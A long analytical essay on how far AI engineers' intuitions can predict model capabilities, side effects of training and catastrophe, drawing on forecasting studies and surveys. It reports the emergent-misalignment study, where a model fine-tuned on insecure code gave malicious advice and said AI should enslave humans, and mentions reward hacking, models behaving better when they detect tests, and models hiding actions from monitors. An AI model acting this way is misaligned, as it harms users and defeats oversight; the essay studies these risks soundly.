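Loss is an average over many tokens, and a particular skill affects only a few of them. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a single day. Their best-known example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80% right. Someone who had worked only with the small versions would have had little reason to expect the largest one to add so well.

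Some of these jumps may come from scoring only the final answer. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.6% of the time. At 80% per step, it solves the problem 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. Steady improvement on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score.

Researchers disagree about how far better methods can remove the irregularity. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, it jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up could also alter the pattern. For example, measuring loss on a different collection of text could reverse which training data appeared better for a task.

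Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They skipped the loss and fitted benchmark accuracy directly to training compute:

−log(Q) = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy, and A and α are positive numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. On twelve benchmarks, the formula predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more compute than those used for the fit, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The largest error, on a set of school mathematics problems, was 5.6 points.

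The two results are compatible because the optimistic one comes from more controlled conditions. Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of training data to model size fixed in this test. They also excluded from the fit any model that scored close to random guessing, where a sudden improvement would be hardest to foresee. A new commercial model may use different data and methods, and much more compute. A speaker quoted in *GPT-4.5* says each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase in compute.

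The training data also affects how well loss predicts capabilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in how well they perform tasks. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on other work in which models with the same loss had the same capabilities, provided that the pretraining data stayed the same. An engineer who changes the data therefore cannot assume that a model with the same loss is as capable as before.

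OpenAI had mixed results forecasting GPT-4's capabilities. Before training finished, its engineers registered forecasts of the model's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI says the forecasts were generally accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. Extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed it.

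### New training data and behaviour after release

An engineer who adds examples to a model's training data usually wants to change a particular behaviour, and can test for that change as soon as training ends. Side effects are harder to find because the engineer has to think of testing for them. Ganguli and colleagues describe one case in which the makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found ways to make it discuss any topic. The fine-tuning had taught the model to play the game without removing its other abilities.

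Reinforcement learning also shapes behaviour, and its reward curves are harder to predict than loss curves. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the best language model scored 0.43 on reward curves and the best curve-fitting program scored 0.13. Even a perfect forecast of the reward would leave the behaviour uncertain, because a model can earn reward in ways its developers didn't intend, which is known as reward hacking.

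Predicting whether safety training will hold after release is even harder. Engineers can test only a small sample of the requests that users will make, and Ganguli and colleagues warn that developers may release a model without knowing how it responds to untested inputs. Engineers may learn quickly if users find a way around the training, but a lack of reports could mean either that the training worked or that nobody has found the weakness yet.

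The table compares seven tasks. A dagger (†) marks an assessment without a direct source.

| Task | Likely cues | Delay before the outcome is known | Repetitions | Clarity of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a bug | Error messages, odd outputs† | Minutes to days, according to *My Research Process* | Very many† | High for crashes, low for silent bugs† |
| Reading a loss curve | The first 10–20% of the curve, according to Zhao and colleagues | Under an hour to months, depending on model size† | Many small runs, few large ones† | High† |
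| Choosing a learning rate | Results from similar settings and smaller models† | Under an hour for the smallest models of Lourie and colleagues | Hundreds of small runs in the same study | High† |
| Choosing a research problem | Earlier results, mentors' reactions† | Months or years, according to *My Research Process* | Few, according to the same essay | Low† |
| Predicting the next model's benchmark score | Compute and smaller models' scores, as used by Krajewski and colleagues | Weeks to months† | A few for each generation of models† | High if the benchmark is sound† |
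| Predicting how new training data will change behaviour | Content of the data, small trial runs† | Hours to weeks for tested behaviour, longer for side effects† | Many small trials† | Medium† |
| Predicting whether safety training will hold after release | Results of tests before release† | Months, with no fixed end† | About once per released model† | Low† |

The first three tasks come closest to meeting both conditions for trustworthy intuition. A formula can use the regular patterns in benchmark scores better than a person can, as long as the set-up stays similar. An engineer may develop good intuitions about the tested effects of new data, but has far less chance to develop them about side effects or behaviour after release.

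### Few large runs, changing methods and flawed benchmarks

Even an engineer at a leading company gets little practice at judging how a full-scale run will turn out. A single large run provides plenty of practice with spikes and hardware faults, but only one final result. Lourie and colleagues note that most of the cost of developing a model comes from experiments rather than the final run. Suppose an engineer predicted whether each of five full-scale runs would meet its target and was right four times. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 19% of the time, so the record is weak evidence of skill.

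Methods also change from one large training run to the next. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, says in *GPT-4.5* that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same system as GPT-4, because the newer model needed more compute than one cluster could supply. *GPT-4.5* also reports that the shortage had begun to shift from compute to data. Epoch AI infers in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that, for GPT-5, OpenAI put more effort into post-training, the stages after pretraining, because it expected better returns there. An engineer who worked on all three models would have long experience, but some of it would be with different problems. *Research is exploration*, a forum comment on research taste, argues that taste "depreciates" as the field moves into new territory and old rules of thumb fit less well.

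Flawed benchmarks can make even fast feedback misleading. Krajewski and colleagues point out that several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions. If the answer key is wrong on 5 questions out of 100, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95. An engineer who had predicted 99 would conclude that she had overestimated the model, even though its correct score was 100.

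Test questions can also leak into the training data. OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, so it excluded the results. A speaker quoted in *GPT-4.5* explains that if a test is too similar to the training data, changes that help a model memorise will seem to make it smarter. An engineer who relied on such a test would get prompt and consistent feedback favouring the wrong changes. To avoid this, OpenAI kept measuring loss on its internal code, which it knew had never been public. This keeps the loss figure reliable, but engineers who want reliable feedback on a model's medical advice or honesty need unseen tests for those too.

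## How accurate are AI practitioners' intuitions when tested?

Only a few studies have compared practitioners' judgments with what later happened, and the results are mixed. Researchers did no better than chance at guessing which of two published ideas worked better, and experienced developers misjudged whether AI tools were speeding them up. But the median forecasts that a group of researchers made in 2016 roughly matched how quickly AI reached a list of narrow milestones. The participants were mostly practitioners in the broad sense, so none of these results are specific to people who train large models for a living.

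### Picking the better research idea

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested something close to research taste in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and had a language model summarise each method without revealing its results. The task was to predict which method had done better on more of the paper's benchmarks.

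Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, took the human test. Five people judged each of the 45 pairs. They all knew the topic of the pairs they judged, and 68% had published on it. Each judgment took about nine minutes.

The five researchers' majority vote picked the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, compared with 50% expected from coin tosses. With so few pairs, the standard error is √(0.489 × 0.511 / 45), or about 7.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 34% to 64%. The researchers may have had a modest skill that the test was too small to detect. But a score this low would be very unlikely if their majority vote were normally right three times in four.

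Wen and colleagues also combined the answers of the most accurate of the five people on each topic, and 60.0% of these answers were correct. They chose these people after seeing the results, so luck inflates the figure. If five people guessed by tossing coins on nine pairs, the best of them would get 69% right on average. The chance figure for this study is probably a little lower, because topics had between 6 and 12 pairs and the researchers' answers weren't fully independent. The 60% score is therefore not evidence that each group contained an expert.

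The researchers didn't agree much either. Each person's answer matched the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers of conference papers. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. If most of the researchers had been responding to the same strong cue, right or wrong, they would have agreed far more often. Mathematical complexity did mislead them, and they often chose the more mathematical idea when it was the one that failed.

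This test may understate how well researchers judge their own projects. Researchers deciding what to try next know the code, have watched earlier attempts fail and can run a small version first, while the participants had only a summary and a few minutes. Both ideas had also been good enough to appear in a published comparison, so the test left out the hopeless ideas that an experienced researcher might reject at once.

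Researchers also seldom practise this kind of judgment. They usually read about a method and its results together, so they don't commit to a guess before they see the results. Someone could read a thousand papers this way and get very little feedback on their predictions.

### The regularities that the researchers had missed

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 older pairs labelled with the winner, which gave it practice that the researchers lacked. They also added a program that searched for related papers. The system was right on 64.4% of the 45 pairs that the researchers had judged. That is seven more correct answers than the researchers' majority gave, a lead that could easily be luck with so few pairs.

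The result on the full test set is much more certain. The system got 77% of 1,585 pairs right, with a margin of error of about 2 points, although at least one idea in each pair was newer than anything the model had learned about. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 had scored about 52%. The outcomes therefore follow patterns that a program could learn from a few thousand examples with answers. The 25 researchers had not learned these patterns, or at least couldn't apply them to these summaries. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the environment had some validity, and the researchers probably lacked practice with feedback, so their poor score doesn't mean that nobody can predict research results.

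The researchers judged only 45 pairs, which Wen and colleagues describe as a challenging subset, so the system's 77% on the full set can't be compared directly with their accuracy. The scoring was also stricter for the system. It answered each question twice, with the ideas in opposite order, and conflicting answers counted as wrong. Random guessing would therefore score 25% for the system, compared with 50% for a person who answers once.

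Some of the regularities may concern how people write papers rather than which ideas work. To check this, Wen and colleagues tested 289 superficial patterns, such as the winning idea being more specialised. The system averaged 81.3% on pairs that fitted a pattern and 68.5% on pairs that went against it, so it did not depend entirely on any one of these patterns, but they could not rule out others. They also tested the system on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas. It got 63.6% right, but 33 comparisons are too few to distinguish this result from guessing. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of these ideas. At that rate, someone working full time would learn the outcome of about 20 predictions a year.

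*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) found that relevant practice could make up for a lack of general ability. A small model (8 billion parameters) fine-tuned on pairs of NLP methods from public leaderboards scored 77.1% on new pairs, while GPT-5, a far more capable model without this training, scored 61.1%. A version also trained to give reasons scored 67.5% on the test set of Wen and colleagues.

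The lead over GPT-5 almost disappeared outside NLP. On pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, the best small model scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%, both above the 25% expected from guessing. The same small model had scored at most 13% on these pairs before it was fine-tuned on NLP, so much of the benefit of that training carried over. Part of the gain may come from more consistent answers, because a model got no credit if it changed its choice when the order of the two ideas was reversed.

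### Does experience in one setting help in another?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, used 2,653 records of real experiments to test how well a language model could predict how much each proposed change would help. The experiments came from nine research environments, each made up of a starting model and its data, code, computing budget and tests. The researchers compared the language model's ranking of the changes with the measured ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

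When the model had records of other experiments in the same environment, its average correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test on a different group of environments, it had records only from other environments, and its correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Records from other environments therefore helped less, although the two gains aren't strictly comparable because the groups started from different levels.

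Access to the records improved the rankings more than a better model or longer reasoning did. In one environment, Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models, and the weakest model with the records ranked the experiments slightly better than the strongest without them. Giving one model much more time to reason raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, but it reached 0.89 with the records and little reasoning.

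Similar cases can also mislead. Wang and colleagues ran a simple program that predicts each result from the most similar past experiments. In its records, variants of Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters, had mostly helped, so it predicted that one variant would also improve a model called Nanochat. Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made it worse. A person who judged the change only by its resemblance to past improvements would make the same mistake.

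Even very capable models have uneven intuition when they lack such records. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) reports how well five of them predicted the effects of 269 ideas on eight machine learning tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, but its predictions shared only 49% of their variation with the real results (R² = 0.49), and it underestimated large changes. That share was 94% on a task about toxic comments and 39% on one about dog breeds, so someone who had seen the model only on the first task would have trusted it far too much on the second.

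All of these forecasters were programs, and people may learn differently. Still, the findings suggest asking an engineer who has a hunch how many results she has seen from the model and code it concerns. Her total years in AI may matter less.

### A side effect that researchers did not foresee

Predicting how training will change a model's behaviour is more relevant to the safety debate than predicting benchmark scores, and researchers failed to predict one important result of this kind. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). Each answer contained code with a security hole and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

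For example, when a user said they were bored, the fine-tuned model might suggest taking old medicines from the cabinet. When asked about AI, it might say that AI should enslave humans. It gave answers like these 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions.

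Betley and colleagues varied the training examples to find out why models trained on insecure code turned malicious. Models trained on secure code did not turn malicious in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, say for a class on computer security. The researchers concluded that the apparent intention behind the code mattered, not just the code. One explanation is that training made the model's whole character more malicious, since a malicious assistant is more likely to slip a security hole into a beginner's program.

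Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers to see whether they would have predicted this. Owain Evans, who supervised the work, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2025 that the respondents were AI and safety researchers and that they "really did not predict this kind of thing". In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called it "a little survey" and said the team had asked for predictions without revealing that it already had a surprising result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a report on follow-up experiments, cites the survey as evidence of "an alarming gap in our understanding of model alignment".

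The survey deserves some weight because respondents answered before they knew the result, so they couldn't claim in hindsight to have predicted it. But Evans didn't report how many people responded or how their answers were distributed, and Betley and colleagues say in their article only that the findings surprised researchers in the field. The team also ran the survey because the result looked strange, so it shows that these researchers' intuitions missed an important case, but not how often they are wrong about training in general.

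Evans told Filan that the team found the effect more or less by accident. They had been testing whether models could describe their own habits, and noticed that models trained on insecure code rated themselves as poorly aligned. Jan Betley then tried a few open-ended questions and got the alarming answers. Evans thinks the original GPT-4 may already have been open to the same effect, which would mean that people had worked with such models since 2023 without noticing it. Their experience gave them no feedback about the effect because nobody had thought to ask a coding model questions such as whom it would invite to dinner.

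Betley and colleagues found that the effect was nearly absent in weaker recent models but appeared in about 20% of answers from GPT-4o and 50% from the newer GPT-4.1. An engineer who had carefully tested only the weaker models would have had good reason to think the training harmless.

Evans described a more practical case to 80,000 Hours. Anthropic trains some models to answer every request, including dangerous ones, to measure what a model could do without safeguards. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic had not intended. Evans said people had been using them to develop new models without realising this.

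### Experienced developers and their own speed

People can also be wrong about work they do every day. In a 2025 trial run by METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities of AI models, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools.

The developers expected the AI tools to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had reduced it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI than when they couldn't. Machine learning experts who made forecasts for the trial did no better, predicting a 38% reduction.

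The developers had finished many tasks with AI and knew roughly how long each one took, but they couldn't compare that with how long the same task would have taken without AI. The manager who never learns how the rejected candidates would have done has the same problem. An AI tool can also make work feel easier without making it faster, and a developer could mistake that ease for speed.

The trial was small, and its results were consistent with anything from almost no slowdown to one of nearly 40%. It is also weak evidence about current tools. METR started a follow-up with newer ones and reported in early 2026 that its raw estimates now suggested a speed-up. But many developers had kept tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, so METR considered the new estimates unreliable and probably too low. The useful finding from 2025 is the gap of 39 percentage points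 between the effect developers believed the tools had on their speed and the effect METR measured, which would matter just as much if the tools had made them faster.

### Staff surveys as safety evidence

AI companies sometimes rely on similar judgments in their system cards, the reports they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of a junior AI researcher, an ability that would have called for stricter precautions. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that their results could no longer rule this out. So Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, asking them whether three months of improvements to the surrounding software could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher.

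The system card gives the final count as zero out of 16, but five people had at first said that this was likely or already possible. Some of their other answers were inconsistent with that view, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The employees' estimates of how much more productive the model made them ranged from 30% to 700%.

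The respondents used the model heavily and could report first-hand where it got stuck. The count of their answers is much weaker evidence than these reports. Almost a third of the respondents changed their answers after a conversation, so they can't all have understood the original question the same way. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers pointed towards stricter precautions. Some of the other eleven might have changed their minds in the opposite direction if questioned too.

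Nobody can score the survey answers, because that would take three months of work on the software and then a fair trial against a junior researcher. The wide range of productivity estimates may partly reflect real differences between jobs. Given METR's trial, though, a company would need to measure at least some of the work before treating the estimates as facts.

### Forecasts of narrow milestones

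The most favourable evidence comes from a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. Machine learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing simple Python programs. For each task, they estimated the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a leading lab could do it.

An analyst checked the list in February 2023 and judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones. The median forecasts implied about 9. To score them, the analyst rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, usually downwards:

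| Forecast after rounding | Milestones | Reached by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The Brier score measures how far such probabilities are from what happened:

B = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to milestone i, and oᵢ is 1 if AI reached the milestone and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0. A 10% forecast adds 0.81 to the sum if AI reached the milestone and 0.01 if it didn't, while a 50% forecast always adds 0.25. AI reached six of the 24 milestones given 10%, so those forecasts add 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04. The seven 50% forecasts add 1.75, and the one 90% forecast adds 0.01 because AI reached that milestone. The total is 6.80, and dividing by the 32 forecasts gives a score of about 0.21.

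The researchers scored 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. They also had the overall pace about right. Their score would have been 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each one 1.5 times sooner. But a person who knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known in 2016 that 31% was the right figure, so the researchers' score is still an achievement, but the comparison suggests that they were better at judging how much would happen than which tasks would come first.

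The researchers got the order wrong because AI advanced faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. The median researcher gave AI an even chance of folding laundry as well as a person within five and a half years, and of writing good Python code within ten. By 2023, AI could write good Python code but still could not fold laundry as well as a person.

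The score depends on some disputed decisions. The analyst's own 90% range for the number of milestones reached was 7 to 15. AI may have been capable of some tasks that no lab attempted, such as beating people at the video game Angry Birds. A critic of the scoring pointed out that when AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, researchers still expected some milestones to be about five years away, but ChatGPT reached them within months. Practitioners also underestimated progress on several benchmarks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest.

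An accurate median forecast is weaker evidence about any one person's intuition than about the group's, because individual errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. If half of a group expects a milestone in 2 years and the other half in 18, the median is 10 years. If the milestone then arrives in 10 years, the median is correct even though every member was wrong by 8 years.

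## Do the conditions hold for judgments of unprecedented catastrophe?

No AI catastrophe has happened, so no engineer has had the practice or feedback that could make her intuition about one reliable. It is harder to say whether the environment is valid, meaning that stable warning signs precede a catastrophe, because there are no past cases to check. Analysts could score the 2016 forecasts of narrow milestones only because they could check whether AI had reached each one.

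### Are there warning signs to learn?

There may be no stable signs that an AI catastrophe is coming. Whether one happens might depend on which company is ahead, who runs it, and what a government decides in a crisis. Kahneman and Klein place long-term political forecasts in what they call a zero-validity environment, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. If the same is true of AI catastrophe, no one can predict it, including people who rely on formulas or careful arguments.

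The other possibility is that signs of catastrophe exist but nobody has seen a catastrophe follow them. Perhaps models that hide their actions from monitoring software nearly always escape human control once they are capable enough. Hiding would then be an excellent cue, but an engineer who had seen it a hundred times would never have seen it end in catastrophe, so she couldn't have learned from experience what it predicts. She might still reach a sound conclusion by explicit argument, but not by recognition.

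According to Kahneman and Klein, it must be possible in principle to specify the cues behind a skilled intuition, even if the expert can't name them. So an engineer who claims to sense a coming catastrophe is also claiming that such cues exist. Researchers could identify the cues neonatal nurses relied on by asking the nurses about infants who had fallen ill. Interviewing engineers the same way would produce a list of things that alarm them, but with no past catastrophes to compare it to, researchers couldn't check which of those things predict one.

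AI researchers disagree about whether an AI catastrophe would come with any warning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by human researchers, describes the two main positions. People who expect gradual progress think weaker AI systems will transform the world first, with visible effects at each stage. Others expect AI to automate AI research, which could compress years of progress into months or weeks inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. Engineers in that laboratory might see the signs, but they would have little time to learn what the signs meant.

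### Practice without any cases

Firefighters learn from imagined fires as well as real ones. Kahneman and Klein suppose that an experienced commander has imagined many fires over years of thinking and talking about the work. AI engineers can imagine catastrophes too, and some do so often. But a commander who imagines how flames will spread can check that against the next burning building. An engineer can only ask whether the imagined catastrophe seems plausible, and a vivid story may seem more plausible each time she tells it. Without real opportunities to learn, Kahneman and Klein write, a valid intuition can only be "a lucky accident".

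Engineers get plenty of practice with today's models, and some of what they learn may carry over to future ones, but nobody knows which parts. GPT-3's skill at addition and the malicious answers that followed training on insecure code both appeared strongly only in the more capable models. A future system that could cause a catastrophe would probably differ from current models by more than the models in these examples differed from each other.

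A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. A test gives the model a limited task and limited access, while customers may connect it to their email, bank accounts or factory controls. A sufficiently capable model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better. An engineer who had read ten thousand test transcripts would then have accurate intuitions about the next test but could still be wrong about the released model. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer call this kind of learning environment wicked.

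### Warnings that remove their own evidence

Suppose an engineer warns that a new model is too dangerous to release. Her company believes her, delays the release and adds safeguards, and no disaster follows. Her warning may have prevented one, or the model may have been harmless. The outcome looks the same in both cases, so neither she nor her colleagues learn whether her judgment was good.

Heeding a warning prevents the event that would have confirmed it, whereas the typhoid physician's own actions caused the illnesses that seemed to confirm his hunches. Over several years, colleagues may start to see an engineer with excellent judgment as an alarmist. She may also draw the wrong lesson herself, and either learn to ignore sound worries or take credit for preventing disasters that were never going to happen.

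Companies could separate good warnings from false alarms by ignoring some at random and seeing what happens. Engineers can do something similar with a worrying loss curve by letting the run continue to see whether it recovers, which at worst wastes some computing time. Nobody could justify the same experiment with a warning of mass death. Reassurances do get some kind of test, because a company that accepts one releases the model. A workplace that heeds its warnings will therefore produce more evidence about reassurances than about warnings, though what a record without disasters shows is a separate question.

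People's responses to warnings also make it unclear what a probability of catastrophe means. A reader's comment beneath *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of a large asteroid heading for Earth. Governments would probably try to divert it, so the chance of an impact is lower than if nobody acted, but the lower figure doesn't mean that nobody needs to act. Forecasters can also calculate the asteroid risk on the assumption that nobody responds. The reader argues that AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of building a good product.

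Two engineers who agree completely about the technology may therefore give different estimates of the risk, one saying 2% because she expects strong precautions and the other 20% because he assumes weak ones.

Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chipmakers turned it into a target because they expected their competitors to keep up with it. Similarly, a forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon may attract the money and talent that make it arrive sooner.

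### A checklist for predictions about AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, applied the research on expertise to predictions of when AI would match human intelligence. Drawing on the work of Shanteau and of Kahneman and Klein, they listed ten contrasts between the features of tasks that experts tend to do well and those of tasks they tend to do badly. They found only one feature that clearly favoured these predictions, which was that people expect and tolerate some errors. They considered the lack of feedback the most serious problem.

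The first two columns below give their list. The third applies it to a judgment they did not assess, namely whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

| Favours good judgment | Favours poor judgment | Judging an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Static material | Changing material | Poor: models and training methods keep changing |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour | Mostly poor: the answer depends on the behaviour of AI systems, companies and governments |
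| Experts agree about the material | Experts disagree about it | Poor: they dispute which evidence matters |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems | Unknown |
| Some errors expected | Few errors expected | Poor for reassurance, better for warnings |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks | Poor |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable | Poor |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only | Mixed: engineers can measure some capabilities, but not the chance that these lead to catastrophe |
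| Problem can be broken into parts | Problem can't be broken into parts | Fairly good: some of the steps are testable |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare | Poor: few forecasting models exist, and hardly anyone has checked them independently |

The chance to correct mistakes was the one feature that favoured predictions of AI's arrival, but it helps less with judgments about catastrophe. Someone who is ten years out about when AI will match human intelligence can revise the estimate. A false alarm about catastrophe is also survivable, though it may be expensive. But if an engineer wrongly says that a system is safe and it causes a catastrophe, there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

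Experts also disagree sharply about the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Armstrong and Sotala argue that if experts with the same training and practice reach opposite conclusions, those conclusions can't come from their skill and experience. This goes slightly too far, because one group may have had more relevant practice, but a listener would need some way to tell which group that was.

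A judgment of catastrophe may also require a prediction about new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from steady work and money, which people often predict fairly well, from progress that depends on insight. Whether engineers will learn to control very capable systems in time may depend partly on insight. In a 2013 post, MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, described how badly David Hilbert, one of the greatest mathematicians, predicted progress of this kind. In the 1920s, he told an audience that they would probably all live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none would see a proof that a certain number was transcendental (not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients). The transcendence proof came within a few years, the proof of Fermat's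 last theorem came in the 1990s, and the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved in 2013.

### The misread spreadsheet column

Armstrong and Sotala also tested their expectation against a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong could assign a single date for human-level AI to 95 of them, 62 from experts and 33 from non-experts. They found that the two groups gave much the same dates. About 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the others placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They concluded that there was no sign of experts adding anything.

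Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this comparison was a mistake. The public spreadsheet recorded how each person had reached their prediction, but not who was an expert. One possible entry for the method was "expert authority", which seems to have meant either that an expert had relied on unexplained judgment or that someone else had relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had that label, and the other 33 did not. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that the finding was based on an error.

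As a result, experts who gave an argument or a model counted as non-experts, including the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted as an expert. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups because they had made several predictions by different methods. Grace thought only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, with 30 more doubtful for other reasons, but this was enough to make the result nearly useless as evidence about experts.

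Armstrong then compared the predictions by profession:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look different, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The differences don't show that experts know more, because neither comparison measured accuracy. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, and MIRI suspected that they were also more likely to publish a prediction.

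This data therefore does not support the claim that experts and non-experts are indistinguishable. The correction does not affect the argument from the ten features, which never depended on the spreadsheet. The data also still shows wide disagreement, since about a quarter of the other AI researchers expected AI within 10 to 25 years and nearly as many expected it to take more than 75. Sarma and colleagues repeated the faulty finding in 2026 without mentioning the correction.

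MIRI also gives two cases where the outcome is known. In a 1973 survey, the most common answer from AI experts was that adult human-level intelligence was more than 50 years away. This looks right so far, but the answer covered everything from 51 years to thousands. In 1989, 43 participants in the World Computer Chess Championship guessed when a program would beat the human champion. The target was clear and chess programs had improved steadily for two decades, but only one participant chose the correct year, 1997. Thirteen guessed too early and the rest too late, including one who answered "never". People who simply extended the trend in the programs' performance came very close, and were more accurate than most of the participants.

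An engineer could correctly predict the year human-level AI arrives and know nothing about whether people will be able to control it. Suppose two engineers both see an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2040. If one thinks the chance of catastrophe after that is 1% and the other thinks it is 50%, their overall estimates of catastrophe are 0.8% and 40%. Studies of timelines contain almost none of the information that would settle their disagreement.

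### The missing reference class

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers. These past cases form a reference class, a set of events similar enough to supply a base rate. Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no useful reference class. They accept that this is a matter of degree, because every event is unusual in some way and choosing a reference class always takes judgment. The choice is easiest for a coin toss, harder for car accidents, and harder still for political events such as a country leaving the euro, which a forecaster can treat as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. It is much harder for extinction from AI. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these comparisons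 helps much with the central uncertainties of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

A forecaster who lacks past cases can sometimes use a reliable theory instead. Scientists have never observed a large asteroid impact, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can model how frequency falls as size increases. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and destroy harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the unknowns concern technical progress and government. They say that a probability given without past cases or a theory is a guess.

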